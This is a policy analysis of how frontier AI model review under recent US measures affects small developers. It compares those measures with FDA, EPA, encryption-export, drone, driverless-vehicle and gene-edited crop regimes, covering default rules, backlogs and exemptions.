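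The letter gives no example of a small company harmed by the secrecy, and few small companies train models that the government would want to review. Those with open-weight models are apparently exempt. Small developers are harmed mostly by uncertainty. Oh writes that people in the industry expect disputes over which models count as "state of the art", and that Meta's and SpaceX's models might not. A small developer with a closed model near that threshold has to guess whether it counts. Open-weight developers have only conflicting press reports as evidence that they are exempt.

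Members of Congress have raised related complaints. In August, several senators asked the administration for its public standards for restricting a model, so that companies and their customers could "understand the rules of the road" (Office of Senator Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). In October, two Democratic senators asked how much the industry had influenced the framework (Semafor, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, 2026).

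Andrew Ferguson, the Trump administration's Federal Trade Commission chair, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A published duty that starts at $500 million in revenue would do little to shield large companies from competition, because it costs them money and their small rivals nothing. A review that only large companies know how to pass would shield them more.

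### When the model underneath is held back

Most small AI companies are customers of the large ones, and a size threshold doesn't help a customer whose supplier has to withdraw a model. Legion, the legal start-up that sued over the June licence requirement, was far too small for any frontier law to cover, but it still lost the model its product ran on. In an 18-day shutdown, a ten-person company with a monthly payroll of $150,000 and a single product built on one model would pay $90,000 in wages while it had nothing to sell, and some of its customers might not come back.

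A partial release can also put small companies without access at a disadvantage. When the government let more than 100 listed institutions use Mythos 5 in June, a small security company that was not on the list had to compete with listed ones that could find flaws faster. The same could happen on a smaller scale whenever a developer gives a model to trusted partners weeks before everyone else, as described in the executive order. The delay may still be justified if the partners are repairing hospitals' and banks' software.

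Large developers may also pass their duties on to exempt companies by contract. Tam advises businesses that use frontier models to check their agreements with AI developers for new safety and reporting obligations. A start-up with no duty to report incidents to California could still have to report them to its supplier, and it can rarely negotiate the supplier's standard terms.

A start-up can keep an open-weight model on its own servers as a backup that no supplier can switch off. The best open-weight models are several months behind the best closed ones, but they are good enough for many products. Switching takes engineering time, though, and a product tuned to one model often works worse on another. The open-weight exemption helps small companies more as customers than as developers, because far more of them run such models than could train one. No one appears to have counted how many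 small companies lost sales in June, or how many had a backup ready.

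## How do regulators of medicines, devices and chemicals clear new products?

Two US agencies, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), have reviewed products before release for decades, so economists can measure some of the costs of review. Procedures differ in whether a company may proceed if the agency doesn't respond. A company can usually begin testing a drug on people if FDA hasn't objected within 30 days, but it can't sell the drug until FDA approves it. Congress changed the default for new chemicals in 2016, and EPA has missed most of its deadlines since then.

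### Testing a drug or device on people

A company or university that wants to test a new drug on people must first send FDA a file on the drug's chemistry, its effects in animals and the planned trial. The trial may begin 30 days after FDA receives the file, unless the agency delays it with a "clinical hold", according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011). A hospital or university ethics board, which protects volunteers, must also approve the trial.

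An FDA hold on a clinical trial takes effect immediately. When FDA was writing the procedure, one commenter wanted companies to be able to exhaust their appeals first, except where volunteers were in danger. FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations Part 3* responds that reviewers have little time to decide, since trials can start after 30 days and may then change a great deal. Once a hold is in place, the trial can no longer go ahead simply because FDA has not acted, and must wait until FDA lifts the hold.

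FDA can let a first trial go ahead by default after 30 days because mistakes at this stage are small and reversible. A typical first trial has 20 to 80 people (Stern 2014, *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*), and FDA can stop it at any point. The voluntary AI review under Executive Order 14409 has the same 30-day default, but it comes before a release to partners rather than a small trial.

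Many academic studies need no filing. For example, a university doctor can usually compare two drugs already on the market without filing, provided the study is not meant to support a new use or new advertising and does not significantly raise the risk to patients.

Device trials follow one of two main routes, depending on risk. A trial that poses significant risk, such as one of a new heart valve, needs both an application to FDA and an ethics board's approval, and the same 30-day default applies. Other trials need only the board's approval. FDA guidance puts daytime contact lenses in the lower-risk group and lenses that people sleep in, which are more likely to cause serious infections, in the significant-risk group.

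The organisation running the trial first judges the device's risk, the ethics board checks that judgement, and FDA can overrule both. This lets a university group test a low-risk device without waiting for FDA approval. The weakness is that the board often belongs to the same institution as the researchers and may not include an engineer.

### From trial to market

The default is much stricter once a company wants to sell a product. A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials, the last involving several hundred to 3,000 people, and then the FDA must approve it. Approval took 23.5 months on average in the data that Stern used.

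*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) describes four ways a device can reach the market. Most low-risk devices (Class I), such as ventilator tubing, are exempt from review, and the maker only has to register its factory. Moderate-risk devices (Class II) usually need a 510(k), a notice named after a section of the law. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. Both devices must have the same intended use. If the new device uses different technology, it must raise no new safety questions and be at least as safe and effective as the predicate.

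A new kind of device with no predicate automatically falls into the high-risk class (Class III), however harmless it is. Since 1997 its maker has been able to ask for De Novo classification instead, by showing that ordinary controls are enough to make the device safe and effective. If FDA agrees, the device becomes a predicate that competitors can cite. High-risk devices, such as pacemakers, need full approval, which normally requires clinical trials.

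Rogers cites a survey of 204 mostly early-stage companies, which put the average FDA-related cost at $24 million for a 510(k) device and $75 million for a fully approved one. The 510(k) route also delayed sales by ten months on average. The companies were reporting their own costs and would gain from lighter rules, so these figures may be too high. Companies with sales of up to $100 million pay reduced FDA fees, but the fees are a small part of the total cost.

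| Procedure | Reviewer | Period in the rules | Default on silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trial | FDA and an ethics board | 30 days for FDA | Trial may start if the board has approved it |
| Device trial, significant risk | FDA and an ethics board | 30 days for FDA | Trial may start if the board has approved it |
| Device trial, lower risk | Ethics board | None | Trial stays barred |
| 510(k) | FDA | 90 days | Sale stays barred |
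| De Novo | FDA | 120 days | Sale stays barred |
| Full approval of a drug or device | FDA | 180 days, often exceeded | Sale stays barred |
| New chemical, before June 2016 | EPA | 90 days, extendable to 180 | Manufacture may start |
| New chemical, since June 2016 | EPA | 90 days, extendable to 180 | Manufacture stays barred |

### How Congress reversed the default for chemicals

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company must notify EPA at least 90 days before it makes or imports a new chemical. Researchers are exempt if they make only the small quantities they need and a qualified person supervises the work. A company that will make no more than 10,000 kilograms a year can apply for a low-volume exemption, which has a 30-day review. Another exemption covers chemicals that will expose people and the environment to very little of the substance. In recent years, EPA has received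 an average of about 500 notices and other applications a year.

Before 2016, a company could start making a new chemical when the review period ended unless EPA had acted to stop it. Companies did not have to run safety tests for the notice they sent EPA, and most notices contained no test data on health. By 2005, companies had submitted about 32,000 new chemicals, and EPA had taken some action to reduce the risks of roughly 3,500 of them. Most of the others may have been safe, but EPA's inaction did not mean it had found them safe.

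A reform Congress passed in June 2016 requires EPA to make a finding on every new chemical. If EPA decides the chemical is unlikely to present an unreasonable risk, the company may begin manufacture. If EPA finds a risk, or lacks the information to judge, it must impose restrictions or a ban. If the deadline passes without a finding, the company still may not begin manufacture, but EPA must refund its fee.

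EPA has rarely met its 90-day deadline. In *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), Congress's auditors at GAO found that EPA typically finished less than 10% of its reviews within 90 days, based on reviews completed from 2017 to 2022. An industry tracker cited in Chemical Processing's *Questions Persist on EPA’s New Chemicals Review Process* showed that EPA met its deadlines for 28 of 399 new chemicals.

These figures do not show that reviews became ten times slower. When a review ran out of time under the old law, it ended and the chemical went on sale, so the unfinished work went unnoticed. Under the new law, the same shortage of reviewers produces a visible queue. EPA also has to do more for each chemical, so some of the delay comes from fuller reviews.

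People disagree about what else delays EPA's chemical reviews. EPA blames a lack of staff and money. Bennett, of the campaign group PEER, told Chemical Processing that 36 scientists handle thousands of requests, and that companies sometimes send little more than the chemical's name and the abstract of one study. But *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays* (Borst, 2025) reports that in January 2025 GAO faulted the lack of a standardised review process, which manufacturers had already complained about. These explanations could both be right, because a better procedure would help a small staff but would not replace the missing data.

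Until January 2025, a company that had applied for a low-volume exemption could still start production if EPA did not object within 30 days. EPA then changed its rules so that these companies, like other producers, have to wait for approval. University chemists are largely unaffected, because the research exemption requires no application.

### A hundred filings and eighty reviews

An invented example shows when each default is cheaper. Suppose an agency receives 100 filings a year and can review only the first 80 in time. Ten of the 100 products are harmful, and a review always catches a harmful product. A harmful product that reaches the market does $20 million of damage. Keeping a harmless one off the market for a year costs $1 million in lost sales and lost benefits to users.

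If the agency's silence permits release, the 20 unreviewed products go on sale each year. On average two of them are harmful, causing 2 × $20 million, or $40 million, in damage. If products can't be released without review, those 20 are held back. Eighteen are harmless, so the delay costs 18 × $1 million, or $18 million, in the first year. In the second year the agency has 120 filings and can still review only 80, which leaves 40 waiting.

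| Year | Filings left waiting if release is barred | Cost of delay if release is barred | Cost of harm if release may go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | $18 million | $40 million |
| 2 | 40 | $36 million | $40 million |
| 3 | 60 | $54 million | $40 million |
| 4 | 80 | $72 million | $40 million |
| 5 | 100 | $90 million | $40 million |

Barring release costs less than allowing it for the first two years and more from the third. By the end of the fourth year, the total cost of delay ($180 million) exceeds the total cost of harm ($160 million). A default that protects the public well when the agency is slightly behind can therefore become very expensive if nobody clears the backlog.

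The result depends on how much damage a harmful product does. With no backlog, the unreviewed group contains nine harmless products for every harmful one, so barring release is better if releasing a harmful product does more than nine times as much damage as delaying a harmless one by a year. If only one product in 100 is harmful, it has to do more than 99 times as much. For a harm that could kill thousands of people, barring release would be better even with a long queue.

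The agency could also reduce these losses without changing the default. Hiring enough staff for 20 more reviews would eliminate both the harm and the delay. Sorting the filings first would help almost as much. If the agency could identify 20 filings that each had only a 1% chance of being harmful, releasing those without review would cause an expected $4 million of damage a year instead of $40 million.

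The rule for what happens when an agency misses its deadline affects how companies and officials behave. If the product can then be released, a company can submit thin data and hope the agency runs out of time. Barring release until the agency decides gives the company a reason to submit better data, but puts less pressure on officials to decide quickly.

### The cost of going first

The first company to bring a regulator a new kind of product may wait longest. Stern (2016), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that FDA took 34% longer, an extra 7.2 months, to approve the first high-risk device of each kind than the second. By a rough calculation, that delay adds more than 7% to the total cost of bringing a device to market. Drugs show no such delay. In Stern's earlier thesis, the first drug for a disease took 19.3 months on average, less than the average for all new drugs.

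Reviewers' need to understand a new technology explained little of the delay in approving the first device in a new product category. For example, FDA approved the first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms, in 1984, and from 1997 it put some redesigned models in new categories. The first device in a new category still tended to take longer, even though FDA already knew the technology.

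Stern attributes the delay mainly to uncertainty about what an application should contain and how FDA would judge it. For nine types of device, FDA published guidance on these questions after approving several devices of that type. Approval times for later applicants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months. Some of that drop may be due to reviewers' experience with the earlier devices. Still, it is the best evidence here that publishing a review's standards saves time. Critics of the secret White House AI framework have asked for its standards to be published.

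Guidance usually comes too late to help the first company that applies. FDA received the first application for a drug-coated stent, a tube that holds an artery open, in 2002. It published guidance in 2008, when five companies had applied and four had approval. In Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, Stern suggests that companies work with FDA early in development to write the standards before anyone applies. This would speed up the first review but also let the first company shape the standards that its competitors must meet.

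Small companies seem to avoid going first. Among the heart and blood-vessel devices the thesis examined for this question, the share of financially constrained companies was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers, depending on the definition. This fits the theory that they cannot afford the extra wait. But a first-of-a-kind device probably also costs more to invent, and that alone could keep small companies out.

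### When FDA made review lighter

Rogers studied what happened when FDA moved types of device into a lower class. He used FDA records, patents and insurance claims to compare the types that moved with similar ones that did not. Twelve types went from Class III to Class II, which replaced full approval with 510(k) clearance. Many more went from Class II to Class I, and most of those no longer needed review before sale.

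Moving devices from full approval to a 510(k) raised patents and new device submissions by 140% to 315% compared with devices that did not move. The number of first-time entrants rose by 600%, though from a base of only one company every ten years for each type of device. Companies with the least experience of FDA delays increased their submissions by about 850%, against 50% for the most experienced. Lighter review thus helped newcomers most, which supports Stern's explanation for their absence among pioneers.

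The effect of this change on safety is less clear. Serious injuries and deaths did not rise by a statistically significant amount, but Rogers's preferred comparison suggests a possible rise in hospitalisations that would matter if it were real. The study covered only 12 types of device, so it could easily have missed a moderate increase in harm. Fiedler's slides on an earlier version of the study, *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, described the safety results for this group as mixed and noisy.

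After the move to Class I, hospitalisations linked to these devices fell by 61% to 71%, and patents were about twice as likely to mention safety. Rogers thinks lawsuits explain this. A company with FDA clearance could use it as a defence in court, much like a safe harbour, and lost that defence when FDA stopped reviewing its device. Safety improved most at large companies, which have the most to lose if they are sued. Small companies had less reason to worry, because they can go bankrupt before paying large damages. Safety did not improve after a similar change in 2015, when the companies had already lost the defence.

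The price findings have been less stable. ProMarket's *For the FDA Fewer Regulations Can Create Safer Products* (2023) reported that procedure prices fell by roughly 35% after devices moved from Class III to Class II. Rogers's 2025 version finds no clear change for that group and a 32% fall for devices that moved to Class I. The 32% figure comes from 15 types of device, which a language model matched to medical procedures. When human coders did the matching, the fall was about half as large.

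FDA chose these devices because it considered them fairly safe and well understood, so the results do not support lighter review for everything. Rogers estimates that moving a device out of Class III makes it less safe if the device has been around for less than about 30 years, and that the threshold for moving from Class II to Class I is about 63 years. These thresholds are rough because they come from fitting straight lines to a small and varied group. Still, it makes sense that lighter review is safer for older devices, since engineers learn how a product fails by watching it in use, and no frontier AI model has been in use for nearly that long.

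Evidence on newer and riskier devices supports the opposite conclusion. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, by the economists Matthew Grennan and Robert Town, compares American rules with the European Union's, which required less testing. In their model, the American level of testing was indistinguishable from the best level for society, while Europe would have gained from more testing. The two studies can both be right because they mostly examine products at different stages of their life cycle.

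### Recalls and long chains of equivalence

Critics of the 510(k) route say it lets dangerous devices through. In 2011 Diana Zuckerman, Paul Brown and Steven Nissen examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that involved a risk of serious harm or death. Eighty of the devices (71%) had come through the 510(k) route, and 21 had full approval.

That comparison leaves out how many devices take each route. FDA clears about 3,000 devices a year through 510(k) notices and gives full approval to a few dozen new ones, so one would expect most recalls to involve 510(k) devices. In 2021, Jonathan Dubin and colleagues made the fairer comparison, of recall rates. Among devices that FDA let onto the market between 2008 and 2017, companies later recalled about 11% of the 510(k) devices and 27% of the fully approved ones. Full approval applies to the riskiest kinds of device, so the higher rate does not mean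 that it makes devices worse. Testing whether stricter review prevents recalls would require comparing similar devices on different routes, and FDA's classification makes such pairs rare.

Chains of equivalence are a better reason for concern. A new device only has to resemble its predicate, which may itself have reached the market by resembling an earlier device. Small changes can add up until the newest device has little in common with any device tested on patients.

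The best-known case is the ASR, an artificial hip with a metal ball in a metal socket. Its maker, DePuy, recalled it in 2010 after about one in eight patients had needed another operation within five years. FDA had cleared the hip without a clinical trial. Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg later traced the clearance back through 95 earlier devices spanning more than five decades. Some of those devices were already out of use because they failed too often, but they still qualified as predicates.

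In 2023 Kushal Kadakia and colleagues studied 510(k) devices that had undergone the most serious type of recall from 2017 to 2021. About 44% had relied on a predicate with a recall of the same type. Devices with a recalled predicate were about six times as likely to be recalled as devices without one. Some kinds of device are dangerous whichever predicate they cite, which could account for part of the difference. But FDA could easily check a predicate's recall history, and refusing predicates with an unresolved fault would leave the quick 510(k) route open to devices that cite other predicates.

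### Clearing software that keeps changing

All these procedures are designed for products that stay much the same after release, but software makers may want to change theirs every few weeks. The maker of a 510(k) device has to file again if a change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This discourages useful updates as well as risky ones.

FDA first tried assessing companies instead of products. It began the Pre-Cert pilot in 2017 with nine participants, including Apple, Samsung and Tidepool, a small non-profit that makes diabetes software. Officials examined how each company designed, tested and monitored its software. Under the plan, a company with a good record could then get a shorter review of its products, or perhaps no review for some low-risk ones.

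The pilot ended in September 2022 without becoming a permanent programme. FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) gives mostly legal reasons. Collecting the same information from ten or more companies would have required approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, so FDA limited the pilot to nine. It also restricted formal use of the new approach to De Novo applications, and participants put forward few suitable products. Any special conditions FDA set for one of these products would also have applied to later equivalent devices, including those from companies outside the pilot. FDA could not make participants provide more information than existing law required, and the information they volunteered was hard to compare.

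In the precertification pilot, FDA collected 250 measures of company performance, including complaints, defects and security, but it had not set any criteria before the first appraisals, so the results were too vague to base decisions on. Reviewers who had not taken part in an appraisal found short summaries confusing. FDA also concluded that a good company appraisal could not replace checks on the clinical performance and cybersecurity of every moderate-risk device. The pilot never affected a real marketing decision, so it provides no evidence on whether precertified companies would have sold safer software.

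Congress took a narrower approach in December 2022, when it gave FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan with the device, describing the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. If FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release those changes without another filing.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software every three months on scans from new machines. Before each release, the software would have to find at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed test, with no more false alarms than before. If a version passed, the company could release it the same day. The company would need a new review to make the software look for tumours, because that is a different use.

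Advance review of planned updates suits a small company, which can plan a year of changes and pay for one review. It also lets the regulator influence the test before anyone knows the result. But the company runs the test itself, and a fixed set of scans may become less representative as hospitals and patients change. The approach also works only if the maker can describe a change before making it. The developer of a general-purpose AI model often discovers what a new version can do only after training it, so it could commit in advance to a set of tests but not to a list of changes.

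## What have licence exceptions, caps and waivers done in other technologies?

Many regulators let companies release products without the individual review that FDA requires for new drugs. The United States lets companies export most encryption under a standing licence exception. It let the first commercial drone operators fly under individual exemptions, capped the number of cars that may be exempted from safety standards, and exempted some gene-edited plants as a category. The encryption and drone exemptions became lasting general rules. Only two makers of driverless vehicles had won exemptions under the cap by late 2026, and a court annulled the exemption for gene-edited plants.

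### Encryption: from licences to a standing exception

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s US law treated most encryption software as a munition, and exporting it required a licence from the State Department. Officials readily approved only those mass-market programs whose keys were no longer than about 40 bits, which allows roughly a trillion possible keys. Companies such as Netscape therefore made a strong version of their software for Americans and a weak one for everyone else. In 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 computers.

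In 1994 the State Department decided that anyone could export a textbook containing encryption source code, but that the same code on a floppy disk needed a licence. Supporters of PGP, an email encryption program, later used this exemption by printing its source code as books, shipping them to Europe and scanning them back into a computer.

The State Department told Daniel Bernstein, another Berkeley graduate student, that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech. He won in the trial court, and in May 1999 two of three appeal judges agreed with him. They objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline and no effective supervision by a court. The appeal court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing.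 A judge dismissed what was left of the case in 2003, so Bernstein never got a final ruling.

The new rules, in January 2000, let companies export encryption with keys of any length to most private customers after a one-time technical review. People who published source code needed no review and only had to send the government a copy or the web address. The lawsuit was one reason for the change, but software companies had also lobbied for years. A 1999 survey from George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries, so the controls were mostly costing American firms sales.

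Today the maker of an ordinary messaging app decides for itself whether the licence exception covers its product, and at most sends a yearly report. Makers of more sensitive products, such as large network equipment or unpublished source code, must file a request with the Commerce Department. They can usually start exporting 30 days later unless the department has put the request on hold, though some sales to foreign governments still need a licence. Since 2021, people who publish source code have had to notify the government only if the code uses non-standard encryption methods.

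Nearly every software company, even a very small one, now relies on these provisions. Criminals and foreign governments also use strong encryption, as American officials had warned, but they could have got it from foreign suppliers. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can measure what the agencies lost. The harm from the old restriction is easier to document. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the short export keys of the 1990s, which programmers had never removed.

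The encryption exception has lasted more than 25 years, mainly because sellers can apply it without an official's help. Before a product ships, its engineers know what it encrypts and how long its keys are. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, it published no comparable criteria.

### Drones: thousands of exemptions, then one rule

Before 2016 an American business that wanted to fly a drone had to satisfy rules written for crewed aircraft or obtain an exemption. Section 333 of a 2012 law let the FAA, the US aviation regulator, grant exemptions, which it described as an interim bridge to a general rule. It began granting them in September 2014, according to Know Before You Fly, a drone safety campaign. Hobbyists were already exempt under another section, so a farmer needed permission to photograph his own crops to decide when to water them, even if his neighbour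 could fly the same drone and take pictures for fun without it.

A backlog of petitions for drone exemptions formed almost at once. By the end of March 2015, the FAA had granted 69 exemptions and had 771 petitions waiting, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Eases UAS Approvals*. At that pace, clearing the backlog would have taken more than five years.

The FAA then sped up approvals in two ways, according to General Aviation News (2015). Exemption holders had also needed permission for each block of airspace, which could take 60 days. From March, a blanket authorisation let them fly at or below 200 feet in most of the country. From April, the FAA approved petitions in summary form if they resembled one it had already analysed. Monthly grants reached 419 in October 2015, a rate that would have cleared the March backlog in under two months. The FAA's *Section 333 Authorizations Granted* eventually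 contained 5,541 entries.

About 90% of the nearly 3,000 companies with exemptions had fewer than ten employees and less than $1 million in yearly revenue, according to a trade association's count reported in Precision Farming Dealer. Case-by-case permission therefore does not have to exclude small firms if the applications are alike and the agency can copy its earlier decisions, though the count leaves out companies that gave up or never applied. The association warned that exemptions were no substitute for finished rules.

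From 29 August 2016, the general rule let anyone who passed a knowledge test fly a small drone for business below 400 feet, in daylight and within sight. Operators who wanted to do more could ask the FAA to waive a particular requirement. The FAA granted nearly 2,000 waivers in two years, close to 200 of them to first responders, according to General Aviation News' *FAA grants nearly 2,000 waivers for drones* (2018). By April 2020 it had granted 3,946, and 92% of those permitted night flying (General Aviation News, 2020).

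When an agency gives thousands of applicants the same permission, it has good evidence that its rule is too strict. In 2021, the FAA began letting drone pilots with suitable lights and training fly at night without a waiver. According to Drone Pilot Ground School (2026), a training company, operators still need a waiver to fly a drone out of sight, or to fly one over people if it is outside the approved categories. The FAA proposed a general rule for flights out of sight in August 2025.

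Serious accidents have been rare. The two best-known American collisions between a drone and a crewed aircraft, with an Army helicopter in 2017 and a firefighting plane over Los Angeles in 2025, both involved recreational flyers who broke the rules. Neither flight required a business exemption. This is reassuring about the exempted operators, but a few well-known cases are not enough to estimate an accident rate.

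The drone exemptions led to a permanent rule partly because each one expired, usually after two years, and covered an activity the FAA could observe. If night flights had gone badly, the agency could have stopped issuing waivers and waited for the existing ones to expire.

### Driverless cars: the 2,500-vehicle cap

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for American vehicles. Many of these standards assume a human driver and require, for example, mirrors and a brake pedal. NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* lists four grounds on which a manufacturer can apply for a temporary exemption. Makers of driverless cars mostly apply on the ground that their vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets the standards. An exemption on this ground covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. A company that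 makes fewer than 10,000 vehicles a year can instead apply on the ground of economic hardship for an exemption of up to three years.

Five driverless applications show how slowly this worked.

| Applicant | Applied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| General Motors | 2018 | Withdrawn in 2020 |
| Nuro | October 2018 | Granted in February 2020 |
| Ford | July 2021 | Withdrawn in 2023 |
| General Motors | 2022 | Withdrawn in October 2024 |
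| Zoox | August 2025 | Granted in July 2026 |

Insurance Journal (2025) reports that NHTSA spent years on several petitions without deciding them. Companies gave up partly because of the delay, but Ford had also closed its self-driving venture, and General Motors stopped funding its own, Cruise, after one of its robotaxis seriously injured a pedestrian.

Nuro's exemption was the easiest case, but it still took nearly 16 months to grant. The company makes a delivery vehicle with no seats and a top speed of 25 mph. NHTSA's *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle* (2020) compared the vehicle with a nearly identical one that had mirrors, a standard windshield and a standard backup camera. The agency found the exempt version at least as safe, because its computer uses cameras instead of mirrors and it carries no passengers for a windshield to protect.

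NHTSA did not have to decide whether Nuro's software drives well, because no federal standard covers driving ability. A company can put any number of driverless cars on the road without NHTSA's approval if the cars have steering wheels and pedals, as Waymo, which dominates the American robotaxi market, does. In July 2026 NHTSA told developers of driverless cars that it had found "a clear pattern" of their vehicles interfering with police and other emergency workers, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). The cap does not address that behaviour in cars with steering wheels and pedals, because they do not need an exemption.

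In June 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) promised to decide most applications "within months rather than years". It blamed the delays on repeated requests for more information and on the difficulty of writing conditions to cover a vehicle's whole life when its software keeps changing (NHTSA, 2025). It now publishes fuller instructions for applicants and sets operating conditions in separate authorisations that it can update.

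Zoox, an Amazon company, was the first to benefit. Its robotaxi carries passengers but has no manual controls, so it needed relief from parts of eight standards, including those on brakes and crash protection. Zoox applied on 22 August 2025, according to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026). The public comment period ran until April 2026. NHTSA (2026) granted the exemption from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. The decision was faster than Nuro's, even though the case was much harder, but it still took just over 11 months.

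The conditions on Zoox's authorisation are stricter than anything in the drone or encryption rules. Zoox must keep trained remote assistants available at all times, stay off the road in bad weather and send monthly reports. NHTSA can change, suspend or revoke the authorisation at its discretion, and can order every vehicle to stop if it finds an imminent danger, according to Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*. Deciding less at the start makes approval quicker but leaves the company more dependent on officials afterwards. NHTSA does put the authorisations in a public file, though, so competitors can see what it expects.

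Zoox has not held the exemption long enough to show whether harm will follow. Shortly before the grant, the company recalled its software over how the cars handle heavy smoke, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*.

A cap limits the damage from a wrong decision. Even 5,000 exempt robotaxis would be fewer than one in 50,000 American vehicles. But a cap also makes each vehicle more expensive, because fixed costs are spread over fewer of them. If designing a car and equipping a factory costs $500 million, that is $100,000 per car for 5,000 cars, but under $2,800 per car at 90,000 cars a year for two years. A rich parent company can absorb the higher cost in order to learn, but a start-up usually cannot.

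The 90,000 figure comes from a House bill, H.R. 7389. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, the bill as introduced would also let exemptions run for up to five years and treat a complete application as approved if the government had not decided within a year. Holland & Knight (2026) report that the version the committee passed had no major provisions on automated vehicles, so the cap increase has apparently been dropped.

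A companion bill would make the cap largely irrelevant. The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* would stop federal standards from requiring manual controls in driverless vehicles, provided passengers can tell the car to stop safely and let them out. Makers would have to write a safety case, a documented argument that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. The bill advanced 12 to 11 in February, according to Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*. It has apparently stalled since.

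NHTSA is rewriting its standards for mirrors, lights, brakes and wipers. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* says individual exemptions may then be unnecessary. NHTSA also announced that exemptions can now cover vehicles that companies built before NHTSA grants them, which helps firms that already have a test fleet.

The move from one company's request to a general exemption was faster for driverless trucks. When a truck stops on a highway, its driver must place warning devices around it, which a driverless truck cannot do. In 2023, Aurora asked to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. The federal trucking regulator refused in December 2024, and Aurora sued. On 7 October 2026, a five-year exemption took effect for every operator of such trucks, including competitors that had filed nothing, according to Land Line's *FMCSA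 exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026). A drivers' association objected that beacons may fail when a truck is on its side. The regulator replied that people also misplace warning triangles, and that it had no data showing beacons fail more often.

### Gene-edited crops: exempt by category

Gene editing changes a plant's DNA at a chosen point, sometimes by making a small deletion that could have arisen by chance. Many regulators have therefore asked whether such a plant needs the same scrutiny as one carrying a gene from another species. An industry-funded survey from 2011 put the average cost of bringing a genetically modified crop trait to market at $136 million, about a quarter of it for regulation. Few universities or small seed companies can afford that.

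In May 2020 the US Department of Agriculture exempted plants with certain single changes that conventional breeding could also produce, such as a deletion or the replacement of one DNA letter. Developers could decide for themselves whether their plant qualified. Asking the department for a confirmation letter was optional, so nobody knows how many plants used the exemption.

Farm and environmental groups sued. In December 2024 a federal judge in California annulled the whole 2020 rule, not just the exemptions, because the department had not adequately explained its decisions. The judge did not find that any exempt plant had caused harm. The department returned to its older rules, under which a developer could write to ask whether a plant was regulated. Many edited plants had avoided regulation this way since 2011, including a mushroom from Pennsylvania State University that browns more slowly.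 The ruling therefore left developers with more delay and less certainty, but it did not close the American market to them.

England has a similar category, but a developer needs official confirmation that a plant is "precision bred" before selling its seed. The Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023 covers plants whose genetic changes could have come from traditional breeding or natural processes, and the detailed rules took effect in November 2025. A scientist who wants to run a field trial only has to notify the government. Food from the plant needs a separate authorisation.

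The European Union's Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that gene-edited plants fall under the full rules for genetically modified organisms. In December 2025, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on a law that would exempt most plants with no more than 20 specified changes, once an authority verifies that they qualify. Plants made to tolerate weedkillers or to produce a known insecticide would not qualify. The rules would apply only two years after the law enters into force, so no crop has used the exemption yet.

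| | US rule of 2020 | England | EU law as agreed in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Listed single changes that breeding could produce | Changes that breeding or nature could produce | Up to 20 changes of listed kinds; some traits excluded |
| Who decides | The developer | The government | A national or EU authority |
| Public record | Only if the developer asked for a letter | Public register | Public database |
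| Information for farmers | No special label | No special label; seed varieties on a list | Label on seed |

The best evidence on who benefits comes from Argentina, where the regulator has decided case by case since 2015 whether a gene-edited organism counts as genetically modified. Agustina Whelan, Patricia Gutti and Martin Lema found in 2020 that local companies and public institutions had developed most of the edited products there, while foreign multinationals dominated conventional genetic modification. Two of the three worked for the regulator, and many of the products were still far from sale, but the pattern is consistent with the lower cost of entry.

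There is no well-documented case of an edited crop making people ill or damaging the environment. Few such crops are on sale, though, and harm from an unregistered plant would be hard to trace. A case from livestock shows why someone should check a developer's judgement. The American company Recombinetics edited cattle so that they would not grow horns, and said the animals contained only the intended change. FDA scientists later looked at the published genetic data and found bacterial DNA that the company had not looked for, including genes for antibiotic resistance. Nobody was hurt, but under a rule that relied on self-assessment, the mistake might have gone unnoticed.

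### Which features carry over to AI models

A cap on units works for cars because each car takes materials and labour to build, and the total harm grows with the number on the road. Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing. If a regulator allowed 2,500 downloads of an open-weight model, anyone who downloaded it could post the weights for everyone else.

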